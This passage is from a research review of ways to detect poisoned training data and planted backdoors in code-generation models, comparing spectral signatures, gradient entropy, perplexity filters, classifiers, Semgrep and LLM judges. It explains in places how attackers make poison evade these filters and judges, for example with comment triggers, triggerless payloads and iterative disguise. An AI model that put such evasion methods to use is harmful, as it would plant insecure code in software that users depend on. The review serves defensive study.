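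In nine of the ten attacks, discarding the highest-scoring 2% of examples removed more than half of the poison, and discarding about 3% removed 80%. Between 62% and 82% of the examples discarded at that point were poisoned. In the tenth attack, numbers in the trigger determined which words of the prompt the model combined into its suggestion, and the defender had to discard most of the data (the paper gives both 60% and 67%) to remove 80% of the poison.

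Even removing 80% of the poisoned files may not be enough. The attacks used 2,800 of them, so 560 would remain, and Aghakhani and colleagues had planted their backdoors with 160. Removing all of the poisoned files meant discarding much more of the data, 85% of it for one of the nine attacks.

Rubel and colleagues then looked at which files had high scores and suspected that the method was detecting near-duplicates rather than backdoors. To get enough poisoned files, they had made 70 altered copies of each of a small number of files. The unaltered originals scored about as high as the poisoned copies, while some clean files that contained the trigger text scored very low.

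To test this, they built new poison from files that were all different. Discarding the top 2% of the data now removed only about 1.6% of the poison, and removing 80% of the poison meant discarding 86% of the data, which is slightly worse than deleting files at random. Two of the attacks became much weaker without the copies, but the others still put the payload in 46% to 64% of the model's completions.

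Repetition probably also explains much of the gap between these results and Improta's. Improta's poisoned examples had no shared trigger. Each paired a different description with a different program, and the flaws came from many vulnerability families. This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also used different models, layers and amounts of data, and neither tested the other's kind of poison.

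In Rubel and colleagues' experiments, the attack with numbers in its trigger also used 70 copies of each file, yet spectral signatures did badly against it. This may be because its files were chosen at random and each copy contained its own list of random words, while the files in the other attacks all contained code for the same task.

Work on general language models supports the idea that repetition helps expose poisoned examples. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the words in the models' responses instead of the models' activations. Poisoned examples formed tight clusters because their malicious outputs were consistent, while clean examples were spread out.

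If repetition makes the poison detectable, a defender can get much of the benefit by removing near-duplicates, which doesn't require training a model first. Rubel and colleagues note that this would also work against their original attacks. But it would not help against an attacker who has a language model write several hundred different programs with the same flaw.

### Choosing the settings

Some failures of spectral signatures may be due to poor settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 configurations, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the vectors and the share of data removed. The task was code summarisation, and the payload was a fixed sentence saying that the function loads safely from disk. They tested three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. After each removal, they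 retrained the model and measured how often the backdoor still worked.

The usual configuration uses ten directions and removes a share of the training data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues report that this was not the best choice in six of their nine scenarios, though the attack success rates they list differ in only five. Some differences were large. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger made of randomly varied code that never runs still worked every time after the usual cleaning, but only 4.29% of the time after cleaning with the best configuration. At 10%, it worked 99% of the time even after cleaning with the best configuration.

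Using more directions helped when there was little poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoors still worked 97.8% of the time on average with *k* of 3 or less, but only 10.8% of the time with *k* of 10 or more. A few poisoned examples add little to the total variation, so the direction that separates them may rank well below the first. For higher rates, Le and colleagues recommend a small *k*, but the evidence is weak. The backdoors' average success rates with small and large *k* were 76% and 82% at 5% poisoning, and 90% and 92% at 10%. Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error.

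Le and colleagues found the best configuration by testing each retrained model with the real trigger, which a defender would not know. They propose a measure that takes less computation, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, but calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. They also suggest estimating the poisoning rate from the model's performance, since a heavily poisoned model scores suspiciously well if the test data contain the same poison as the training data. This worked when the planted output was a fixed sentence, which is easy to predict, but may not work for insecure code that varies from program to program.

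They also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising *k* from 10 to 50 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another. The simplest trigger, a fixed piece of code, still worked every time. These experiments show that the settings matter, but none of them involved generating code, so they don't show which settings would catch an insecure Flask page.

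### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean data can also teach a model to react to certain words as if they were triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this a natural backdoor. In one of its examples, a programmer asks a code search model for code that reads credentials from a file, and one of the results is an insecure snippet with a secret key written directly into it. Renaming a variable in that snippet from `path` to `filename` moved it from sixth place to second.

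They found these natural triggers by searching for tokens that change a clean model's output in a chosen direction. The effect was strongest in defect detection, which means classifying code as faulty or not. Triggers flipped an average of 68% of the model UniXcoder's answers in that task. In code summarisation and code repair, most success rates were below 10%. Code repair involves writing code, but the researchers tested only whether a trigger could swap one symbol for its opposite, such as `==` for `!=`.

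Uneven data seem to be one cause. For example, the word `filename` occurs unusually often in code whose description mentions files, so the model learns to rely on it. Removing such words from a trigger weakened it much more than removing other words did.

Natural triggers are also harder to see in a model's activations. In a CodeBERT model with a planted backdoor, adding the trigger moved an example's vector by an average distance of 7.82 in the last layer, and the triggered examples formed a separate cluster. In a clean CodeBERT model, natural triggers moved the vectors by only 2.82, and the triggered examples stayed mixed with the rest.

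Chen and colleagues tried activation clustering as a defence, removing the examples it flagged and training on the rest. In defect detection, this reduced the success rate of natural triggers from 37.7% to 23.6% for CodeBERT but raised it from 6.4% to 11.9% for CodeT5. In code summarisation, it made all three models more vulnerable.

Attackers may be able to hide by using natural backdoors, which are links that already exist in clean data, such as one between a common variable name and an insecure coding habit. Poisoned examples that strengthen such a link would probably stand out less than examples with an invented trigger, though the attack might be weaker.

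### Gradients instead of activations

A newer method, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses the gradient of each training example, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that example more probable. It calculates the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the last internal vector into a score for every possible next token. It does this for one example at a time, before fine-tuning, so it can score examples without comparing them with each other.

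The gradient of this layer is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strong it is in each of its main directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest and divides each by their sum to get shares *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>16</sub>. It then calculates how evenly the shares are spread, a quantity called normalised spectral entropy:

*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>16</sub> log *p*<sub>16</sub>) / log 16.

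The entropy is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. For example, with four singular values, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.12, while four shares of 0.25 give 1. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy than clean ones. GradSentry plots the distribution of entropies across the dataset and removes the examples above the dip between the two peaks, or above 0.7 if there is no clear dip. The defender therefore doesn't need to guess the poisoning rate.

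Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on question answering with Llama-2-7B, using four datasets and four kinds of trigger. The method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoors never worked after those examples were removed. Average recall stayed at 100% at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, but the F1 score ranged from about 70% to 99.9%. At the lowest F1 score, nearly half of the flagged examples were clean.

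This is far better than anything in Improta's experiments, but the attacks were much easier to detect because the payload was always the same text, an invitation to click on a link, added to a normal answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high entropy to the model having to learn two things at once from a poisoned example, the normal task and the reaction to the trigger. In triggerless poisoning, the model has no trigger reaction to learn.

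The mathematics also suggests a simpler explanation, that GradSentry is partly measuring the length of the answer. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict, and each term points in a single direction. A short answer can therefore produce only a few directions, and adding a sentence allows many more. To the extent that GradSentry measures length, it would have little difference to detect in code. In Improta's dataset, secure programs averaged 44 tokens and insecure ones 50.

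Reddy, Abbas and colleagues found in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) that insecure code can leave a trace in gradients. They studied two models that had become harmful on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code (emergent misalignment). They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure training examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of the models' harmful answers. In a randomly chosen pair, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% for guessing.

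This method requires examples of the harmful behaviour from a model that has already learned it. Reddy and colleagues could get them by asking ordinary questions, but such questions would not bring out the payload of a targeted backdoor. A defender would have to find the payload before the gradients could help trace it.

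## Looking for unnatural code in the training data

To get activations and gradients, a defender has to run a large neural network on every training example. A defender can also search the code itself for tokens that don't fit their surroundings. Programmers write repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of it, and a trigger inserted by an attacker tends to be harder to predict.

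### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>.

Some methods use the logarithm of this number, called cross-entropy, which rises and falls with it.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. The product of the probabilities is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. An attacker then inserts a fifth token that the model gives a probability of 1/1,024. The product falls to 1/16,384 and the perplexity rises to about 7. Deleting the token brings the perplexity back to 2. In a real program, the effect of an insertion is often larger because it also makes the tokens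 after it harder to predict.

The same insertion raises perplexity much less in a long file. In a file of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, it raises perplexity only from 2 to 2.01.

Attackers have good reasons to choose unusual triggers. A rare trigger is unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, and a model learns to react to it more easily because it has few existing associations. Such a trigger raises perplexity in the same way whether the payload is cross-site scripting or weak encryption, so the defender doesn't have to know which type of vulnerability was planted.

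### How KillBadCode finds a trigger

KillBadCode, the filter that Sun and colleagues built on this idea, works as follows:

1. Train a 4-gram model on a small set of clean code. Such a model predicts each token from the three before it, by counting which sequences occur how often. About 2,000 snippets were enough, and training took 14 seconds at most.
2. Calculate the cross-entropy of each snippet in the suspect dataset.
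3. Delete one token from the snippet, recalculate, put the token back and move on to the next. Whenever a deletion lowers the cross-entropy, record by how much.
4. For each distinct token, add up the recorded reductions across the whole dataset.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers.
6. Remove every example that contains any of them.

The fourth step is the important one because ordinary code is full of tokens that are hard to predict, such as unusual variable names, so it is hard to tell from a single snippet which token an attacker added. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, deleting the harmless token `hex` from a snippet made more difference than deleting the trigger `rb`, but `rb` had a much larger total over the whole dataset. Suppose that deleting `hex` lowers the cross-entropy by 0.9 in each of the 30 snippets where it occurs, while deleting `rb` lowers it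 by 0.2 in each of the 500 where the attacker has put it. The total reduction is then 27 for `hex` and 100 for `rb`.

Larger language models were much worse at separating poisoned examples from clean ones. On a defect detection dataset poisoned with the trigger `rb`, the 4-gram model found all the poisoned examples and flagged 3.81% of the clean ones. CodeBERT found 60% of the poisoned examples and flagged 65% of the clean ones. CodeLlama found all the poisoned examples but flagged 93% of the clean ones, and it took over 21 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the 4-gram model. Sun and colleagues think that the larger models use so much context that one odd token hardly affects their predictions. The 4-gram model predicts each token from only the previous three, and its training data did not contain the trigger.

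### What the KillBadCode results show

The tests covered four tasks. Defect detection classifies C code as faulty or not, clone detection decides whether two Java snippets do the same thing, code search ranks Python snippets for a query, and code repair rewrites faulty Java code. Only code repair produces code, and its payload was a fixed program that only exits.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training examples with each of five kinds of trigger. They report 100% recall in all 20 combinations. The table shows the false positive rates, in per cent.

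| Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token added to a name | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 or 1.5 (the paper gives both) |
| One of five tokens added to a name | 5.2 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed code that never runs | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Varied code that never runs | 14.9 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Renamed variable | 23.4 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 3.8 |

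The average false positive rate is just under 7%, although the paper's abstract gives 8.3%. At 7%, in a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the filter would remove about 690 clean examples along with the poison, for a precision of 13%. The paper lists precisions between 78% and 100%, most of which would fit a dataset that is about half poison.

Losing 7% of the clean data may be worth it. Models trained on the filtered data did their normal tasks almost as well as before, and in code repair the average attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 3.8%.

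However, one of the code repair results suggests that the recall of 100% may be slightly too high. After filtering, the backdoor with five alternative tokens still worked 15% of the time, while a model trained on clean data never wrote the payload. If the filter had removed every poisoned example, the retrained model would not have learned to write it.

The results also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as the tokenizer. KillBadCode uses CodeLlama's. When Sun and colleagues used CodeBERT's instead, average recall in defect detection fell from 100% to 8%. They suspect that CodeBERT's tokenizer cuts code into larger pieces, so a short trigger inside a variable name never becomes its own token. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check in advance whether the tokenizer will isolate it.

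The lowest poisoning rate in the tests was 1%, five times the rate that Aghakhani and colleagues needed for their attacks. Since a trigger's total grows with the number of files that contain it, a rarer trigger may not rank in the top ten. The method also picks ten tokens from every dataset, so it removes some examples even from a clean one.

### Triggers designed to look natural

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to choose a trigger that looks natural. Sun and colleagues tested two such attacks. In the first, a language model blended the trigger with a word that suited the context. In the second, the attacker tried several combinations of trigger and variable name and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. The filter's average recall was still 96% against the first attack and 95% against the second.

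Another candidate trigger was `get`, which occurs in 61% of the Python examples in the code search dataset. It barely disturbs the code, but it made a weak trigger because the model had already learned to associate it with many other things. The best argument for KillBadCode is that a trigger natural enough to evade it may be too weak to work.

However, the argument applies best to single tokens. An attacker can also combine common words into a rare phrase, which is easy to put in a comment. Sun and colleagues say that KillBadCode isn't suited to triggers in comments. That excludes the trigger in the Flask example, as well as the licence notices and copyright lines that several attacks on code generation use. They also left out triggers that a language model writes afresh for each example, because people had to review the results by hand. An older detector had already struggled with these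 triggers.

### Earlier filters

KillBadCode's use of token deletion is based on ONION, a defence for ordinary text that Qi and colleagues published in 2021. ONION removes one word at a time from a sentence and flags the word if the perplexity falls by more than a threshold. It tests each text separately and does not add up results across the dataset.

This works badly on code, where deleting a normal token such as `static` can also lower the perplexity. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ONION flagged between 34% and 86% of the clean examples and found between 7% and 49% of the poisoned examples. In all 20 combinations, it flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones, so picking examples at random would have worked better.

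*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CodeDetector, which looks for triggers without using perplexity. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and uses integrated gradients to find the tokens that most influence its predictions. The defender then inserts each of these tokens into every example in a test set. If a token lowers the model's score by 30% or more, the defender treats it as a trigger and removes every training example that contains it.

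With 2% of the data poisoned, CodeDetector found every poisoned example when the triggers were fixed, with precision from 0.74 to nearly 1. ONION's precision on the same data was below 0.03. But when a language model wrote a different trigger for each example, CodeDetector's recall fell to 0.41 and its precision to 0.38.

Sun and colleagues identified another weakness. A trigger can be a whole statement in which no single token has much effect. In one such case, the most influential token lowered the model's F1 score by only 0.01, far less than the 30% drop that CodeDetector requires. The researchers had to rebuild CodeDetector from its description, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it.

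For code generation, the defender also needs a score that the payload makes worse. If the score measures whether the generated code passes functional tests, inserting the trigger doesn't change it, because the insecure Flask page passes the same tests as the secure one.

### A classifier trained on known poison

A defender can train a classifier to learn from examples what makes code unnatural, instead of deciding this in advance. CodeGarrison, by Ghannoum and Ghafari, first uses Code2Vec, CodeBERT and FastText to turn each snippet into embeddings, which are vectors that summarise its content. Code2Vec works from the syntax tree, and FastText works from pieces of words. A neural network then classifies the snippet as clean or poisoned. Ghannoum and Ghafari built and tested CodeGarrison on a dataset of 250,000 Java snippets, half of them altered by one of four techniques: DAMP, MHM, ALERT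 or CodeFooler.

The second column of the table shows accuracy when the training data included that technique, and the third shows accuracy when it did not.

| Technique | Technique in training data | Technique held out |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| MHM | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| ALERT | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| CodeFooler | 90.3% | 60.9% |

For three of the techniques, leaving them out made almost no difference, probably because they are similar. All three rename things or add unused code, and all three shift the embeddings noticeably. CodeFooler also renames things, but in the one example Ghannoum and Ghafari show, the embeddings before and after are almost identical. To a human reader, CodeFooler's changes look the most suspicious of the four because its names are long or meaningless, so a change that looks unnatural to a person may not shift the embeddings much.

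The 60.9% figure also makes the detector look better than it is. With CodeFooler held out, CodeGarrison found 77% of the poisoned snippets, but its precision of 58% implies that it also flagged about 55% of the clean ones.

Even on familiar techniques, the false alarms would be a burden in practice. The figures for MHM imply a false positive rate of about 6.5%. At that rate, on the fine-tuning set of Aghakhani and colleagues, the classifier would find nearly all of the 160 poisoned files but also raise about 5,200 false alarms. Ghannoum and Ghafari's own tests don't show this problem because half of the snippets in them were poisoned.

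The CodeGarrison paper presents its method as an improvement on ONION, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's figures for ONION conflict. The detailed results give ONION an accuracy of 89% to 91% on the four techniques, while the summary of the same comparison gives 42% to 54%.

None of these experiments used a code-generation model. The four techniques are meant to make a model misjudge a snippet, for instance by predicting the wrong function name, and none of them plants a security flaw. A defender could train the same kind of classifier on insecure code, but would have to collect examples from particular vulnerability families, and the CodeFooler result suggests the classifier might perform poorly on other families.

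### When the poison looks ordinary

Rubel and colleagues measured perplexity on their ten attacks, which do target code generation. In most of these attacks, one word of the trigger varied from file to file. The researchers tried three ways of ranking the training files.

The simplest method was to calculate each file's perplexity under a clean CodeGen model and discard the files with the highest values. At best, discarding 2% of the data removed 3.18% of the poison, and removing 80% of the poison meant discarding at least 48% of the data. With random deletion, discarding 2% of the data would have removed 2% of the poison, and removing 80% of the poison would have meant discarding 80% of the data, so high perplexity is a real but very weak sign of poisoning. The files were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and the attacker had changed only a few tokens in each poisoned file.

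The second method instead looked for files with unusually low perplexity under the poisoned model, which should predict the trigger text well because it saw that text many times in training. For nine of the ten attacks, discarding the 2% of files with the lowest perplexity removed 47% to 60% of the poison, and removing 80% of the poison required discarding 3% to 6% of the data.

This was nearly as good as spectral signatures, but it also depended on the near-copies, because a model predicts repeated text well whatever the text contains. When Rubel and colleagues built the poison for path traversal (CWE-22) from files that were all different, the method performed close to chance. Discarding 2% of the data caught only 1% of the poison, and catching 80% of the poison required discarding about 72% of the data.

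The third method looked for a sudden jump in perplexity from one token to the next, which the varying word in the trigger should cause. It did badly even with the copies in place, and removing 80% of the poison would have required discarding more than half of the data. Sudden jumps are common in normal code, which is full of new names and strings.

Rubel and colleagues' attacks are also difficult for KillBadCode, though it might do better than these methods because it adds up small effects across files. The trigger is in a comment, and the odd word is different in each file, so no single token would build up a high total. Sun and colleagues did not test such attacks.

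When poisoning uses no trigger, a filter can only look for the payload, such as the direct call to Jinja2 in the Flask example. The token `jinja2` may not appear in the 2,000 snippets used to train a 4-gram model, so it might get a high score. But the name of any uncommon library would also get a high score, and the filter would delete the harmless files that use that library.

Other payloads would stand out even less. Switching an encryption setting to ECB replaces one token with another that programmers also use. The line that accepts connections on every network interface is so common in tutorials that the secure version may well be less predictable. A filter that removes unnatural code would then be more likely to remove the secure version than the vulnerable one.

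Natural backdoors, which are links that a model learns from clean data, pose the same difficulty because they involve ordinary names in ordinary places. Chen and colleagues tested defences applied before, during and after training. The only defence that worked consistently makes a trained model unlearn a trigger that the defender has already found.

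## Checking code for any vulnerability with static analysers and language models

An attacker can make poisoned examples look ordinary, but the payload still has to be insecure. A defender can therefore search for insecure code, either in the training data or in a trained model's output. The defender doesn't have to specify the type of vulnerability, but the tool needs some way to recognise insecure code. Static analysers use rules written by people, and language models use patterns learned in training.

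### How a rule matches code

Semgrep is a static analyser that compares code with patterns. Semgrep's *direct-use-of-jinja2*, the rule for the kind of flaw in the Flask example, contains four alternative patterns. One of them, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
$TEMPLATE = jinja2.Template(...)
...
$TEMPLATE.render(...)
```

`$TEMPLATE` stands for any name, as long as it is the same name in both places. The dots in brackets stand for any arguments, and the dots on their own line stand for any code in between. The pattern therefore matches a program that creates a template called `page` and renders it ten lines later. Semgrep compares the grammatical structure of the code, so spacing and line breaks don't affect the match.

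A match shows that the program uses Jinja2 directly, but not that anyone can exploit the program. Semgrep's published examples of code that the rule should flag include one that turns on escaping for HTML files, which normally prevents cross-site scripting. Semgrep lists the rule's confidence as "low" and classes it as an audit rule, which points reviewers to code worth checking. In its guide to cross-site scripting in Flask, Semgrep recommends banning direct use of Jinja2. That may be a sensible policy for a company's own developers, but a defender who filtered training data this way would also delete harmless programs.

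An analyser with many rules can check code without being told which vulnerability family to look for, but its rules are in effect a long list of the families it can detect. Many of Semgrep's rules are public, so an attacker can run them on the poison before publishing it. Rubel and colleagues found that such rules missed almost all of the poison in attacks designed to evade them, even when the researchers added some rules of their own.

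### Semgrep on poison without a trigger

Improta ran the free version of Semgrep on the same triggerless poison that spectral signatures and activation clustering had mostly missed. The rules came from official and community collections based on the CWE Top 25 and the OWASP Top Ten, a similar list for web applications. Semgrep inspects the data rather than a model, so each poisoning rate has one result.

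| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples found | Poisoned examples missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 91 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Each dataset had 1,200 examples, so Semgrep wrongly flagged 7.6% of the clean one. Its F1 score at 5% poisoning equalled the best score that activation clustering reached at 20%. Semgrep's F1 score rises with the poisoning rate, and nearly all of the improvement comes from precision, because there are more poisoned examples to find and fewer false alarms. Recall stays near 0.6, so Semgrep does not get much better at recognising poisoned examples.

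False alarms fell by 58%, from 91 to 38, while the number of clean examples fell by 20%, from 1,200 to 960. Improta created the poison by replacing secure programs with insecure versions of the same programs. If the rest of the data stayed the same, 53 of the 240 replaced programs (22%) had caused false alarms, compared with 4% of the 960 that remained. Semgrep seems to have raised most of its false alarms on programs for tasks where a coding mistake would be dangerous. This is plausible because the secure and insecure versions often handle the same user input and call the same libraries.

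Semgrep also misses poisoned examples. If a defender deleted everything it flagged at the 5% rate, 25 of the remaining 1,085 examples (2.3%) would still be poisoned. That is not far below the 2.9% that was enough for one of Cotroneo and colleagues' attacks, so the filter would weaken such an attack but might not stop it.

Semgrep probably did better on this dataset than it would in practice, for two reasons. The dataset draws on existing collections of known weakness types, which are the kind of flaw people write rules for. Improta also checked by hand that the clean programs were secure, whereas real training data contain flaws that no attacker planted and that Semgrep would correctly flag. The results aren't broken down by vulnerability family, so it is unclear whether Semgrep missed a few families completely or some examples of each.

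### Asking a language model about disguised code

A language model can recognise insecure code that matches none of a static analyser's rules. The defender gives the model a piece of code and asks whether it contains any vulnerability, or a particular one. Yan and colleagues needed a language model for this check in CodeScan because the CodeBreaker attack disguises its payloads from static analysers. They compared three models on a benchmark of 300 pieces of vulnerable code.

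The benchmark covers 15 vulnerabilities, with 20 samples of each. GPT-4 rewrote half of the samples to get past static analysers. It disguised the other half further, until detectors that use GPT-4 also failed to recognise the flaw. Yan and colleagues then asked each model two questions about every sample. In the open question, they asked for up to three vulnerabilities, if there were any. In the named question, they gave the actual vulnerability and asked whether the code contained it. The paper calls these "zero-shot" and "one-shot" prompting, though the second prompt adds the name of the flaw.

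The table shows how many of the 150 samples in each half the models recognised, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Samples and question | GPT-4 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised from static analysers, open question | 54 | 142 | 137 |
| Disguised from static analysers, named question | 101 | 150 | 149 |
| Disguised from GPT-4 as well, open question | 18 | 142 | 133 |
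| Disguised from GPT-4 as well, named question | 34 | 147 | 150 |

Naming the vulnerability cut GPT-5.4's misses from 30 samples to one, and GPT-5 mini's from 16 to three. It also helped GPT-4, which still missed more than three quarters of the heavily disguised samples. Even without the name, the newer models did much better than GPT-4.

Detection rates varied more between vulnerabilities than the averages suggest. More than a third of GPT-5.4's misses were programs that accept connections on every network interface. With the open question, it recognised this flaw in three of ten samples in the first set and six of ten in the second, but with the named question it recognised all 20. GPT-5 mini found direct use of Jinja2 in only four of the ten samples disguised from static analysers, but in all ten of the more heavily disguised ones, perhaps because the heavier disguise looked suspicious.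 An attacker who knew which judge the defender used could choose a payload that judge often misses.

The network example also suggests why naming the flaw helps. Whether accepting connections on every interface is a flaw depends on who is supposed to reach the program. With an open question, a judge may detect the setting but classify it as normal, or list other problems first. The named question specifies that the defender counts the setting as a flaw, so part of the gain may come from defining the flaw rather than from detecting something hidden.

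The exact wording of an open-ended question may matter too. When Yan and colleagues tested the Jinja2 payload that GPT-5 had disguised, they asked for confirmed vulnerabilities only. GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the code did but did not classify it as a confirmed vulnerability. GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano reported a flaw, though not the right one. A defender who deletes any file reported to have a serious flaw, whatever its type, would have deleted this one based on those reports.

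All 300 samples in the benchmark are vulnerable, so the results measure how much naming the family improves recall, but not how often it leads to false alarms. A judge that answered "yes" to every question naming a family would score 100%. Naming the family could itself cause false alarms, because it suggests an answer.

### False alarms from language models

GPT-5 mini raised some false alarms as the judge in CodeScan, where it is always asked about a named vulnerability. It caused three of the five errors that Yan and colleagues describe. In one case, the scanned model had written a garbled expression that resembled a setting that opens every network interface. The expression was invalid, but GPT-5 mini treated it as the real setting.

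*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested models on functions with and without vulnerabilities. Every leading model wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the functions without vulnerabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro called 60% of all 150 samples vulnerable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 69% vulnerable. The paper attributes the false positives to too many examples of vulnerable code in security training data, and it argues for specialised security models. A model with a 15% false positive rate would flag 180 of Improta's 1,200 clean examples, about twice as many as Semgrep did, although the two tests used different code.

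Language models also have trouble telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version. The PrimeVul dataset contains such pairs, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts that models rarely classify both versions correctly. The models in that paper's preliminary study made almost no errors about the local structure of a program, so their wrong verdicts came from assessing its security incorrectly, not from misreading the code. Semgrep seems to have had the same trouble with the secure versions in Improta's data. This weakness is serious against triggerless poisoning, because the attacker changes only the part of a secure program that makes it secure.

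A judge given only a single function often lacks the information to tell whether it is vulnerable. A dangerous-looking line may be harmless because another part of the program has already checked the user's input. Many training examples also lack this context. For instance, most programs in Improta's dataset are too short to show where the input comes from.

### Searching complete programs

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) compared open questions with questions that named the type of flaw, using complete programs. They gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability that an outsider could exploit. They tried five prompts, three times each. One prompt said little more than "Find vuln.", two asked for flaws from the OWASP Top Ten, and two named the correct type of flaw.

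The models generally found the known flaw more often when the prompt named its type, but MiniMax M2.5 did worst with one of the prompts that named the type and best with one of the general ones. Claude and the Qwen models also listed fewer findings per report when the prompt named the type. That may mean fewer false alarms, but Neef and colleagues checked only whether each report contained the known flaw, so some of the other findings may have been real flaws.

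Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, finding the known flaw in 38 of 60 attempts. All 38 successes came from the 45 attempts on three of the plugins. On the fourth, which had a cross-site scripting flaw, all six models failed in all 90 attempts, including the 36 that named cross-site scripting. Naming a flaw doesn't help if the model can't follow it through the program.

Neef and colleagues consider the hint fair because a defender could repeat the prompt for each common and dangerous type of flaw, but the defender would then again need a list of those types.

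Newer systems do much better at open searches, in which nobody points them to the vulnerable code. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searched code that experts and automated tools had already examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. A system using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, reached a similar precision in October 2026, when 94.5% of its reports on a company's production code were true.

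These results are consistent with the high false positive rates for single functions. Unlike a judge that reads an isolated snippet, an agent that works on a complete program can look up where an input comes from. It can also test a suspected flaw by constructing an input meant to trigger it, and drop the finding if nothing happens.

A defender whose training data include complete repositories can now realistically run an open search, and most of the vulnerabilities it reports should be real. Many training pipelines cut code into pieces, so the defender would have to keep the repositories whole until the search is finished. Small collections of short programs, such as Improta's, do not provide enough context for an open search.

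It is less clear how many vulnerabilities such a search would miss. Lbath and colleagues measure precision rather than recall, because nobody knows which flaws a system has overlooked in real software. Recall matters at least as much for a filter against poison, because a few dozen remaining poisoned examples can be enough for an attack. Most of the flaws found in these searches were also accidental, so nobody had disguised them. An attacker can run the same models on a payload and keep rewriting it until they detect nothing, as Yan and colleagues did with GPT-5.

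### Insecure code that nobody planted

Even a perfect vulnerability detector could not reliably identify poisoned code, because programmers also write insecure code by accident. The recent searches have found a lot of it. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the code, monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times the 2025 level between July and October 2026. Few entries name the tool that found the bug, so it is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI. Some of the old bugs were in the Linux kernel and other open-source software that code models have very probably trained on.

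If 2% of the clean files in Aghakhani and colleagues' fine-tuning set contained an accidental vulnerability, a perfect vulnerability detector would flag those 1,597 files along with the 160 poisoned ones. All the flagged files would be vulnerable, but only 9% of them would be poisoned.

Models learn these accidental flaws too. The clearest example is `s.bind("", 0)`, which clean models often write and which Yan and colleagues told their judge to ignore. The empty address makes a program use every network interface on the machine, and the zero lets the operating system choose a free port. Programs often run this line only to find a free port and then close the socket, which exposes little. But if a program keeps the socket open and waits for connections, other machines may be able to reach a service that its author meant to keep private.

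Security tools report this setting as a flaw. Semgrep's rule for it explicitly mentions the empty address. GitHub classes the equivalent rule for the analyser CodeQL, *Binding a socket to all network interfaces*, as an error and rates its precision as high. A judge that flagged the line would therefore be right by the usual definition, but it would have made CodeScan report unpoisoned models as poisoned.

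A scan that doesn't assume a particular vulnerability family would have to ignore many such lines, one for each insecure pattern that models learn from ordinary code. A defender could find some of these lines by running the same prompts through a model known to be clean, but may not have such a model.

A defender filtering training data can delete every file that a detector flags as insecure, without having to work out whether an attacker planted the vulnerability. The resulting model should also learn fewer of the mistakes that ordinary programmers make. However, it loses whatever else it could have learned from those files, some of which will be secure files flagged by mistake. This doesn't work for checking a finished model, because every model writes some insecure code and the defender would have to reject them all.

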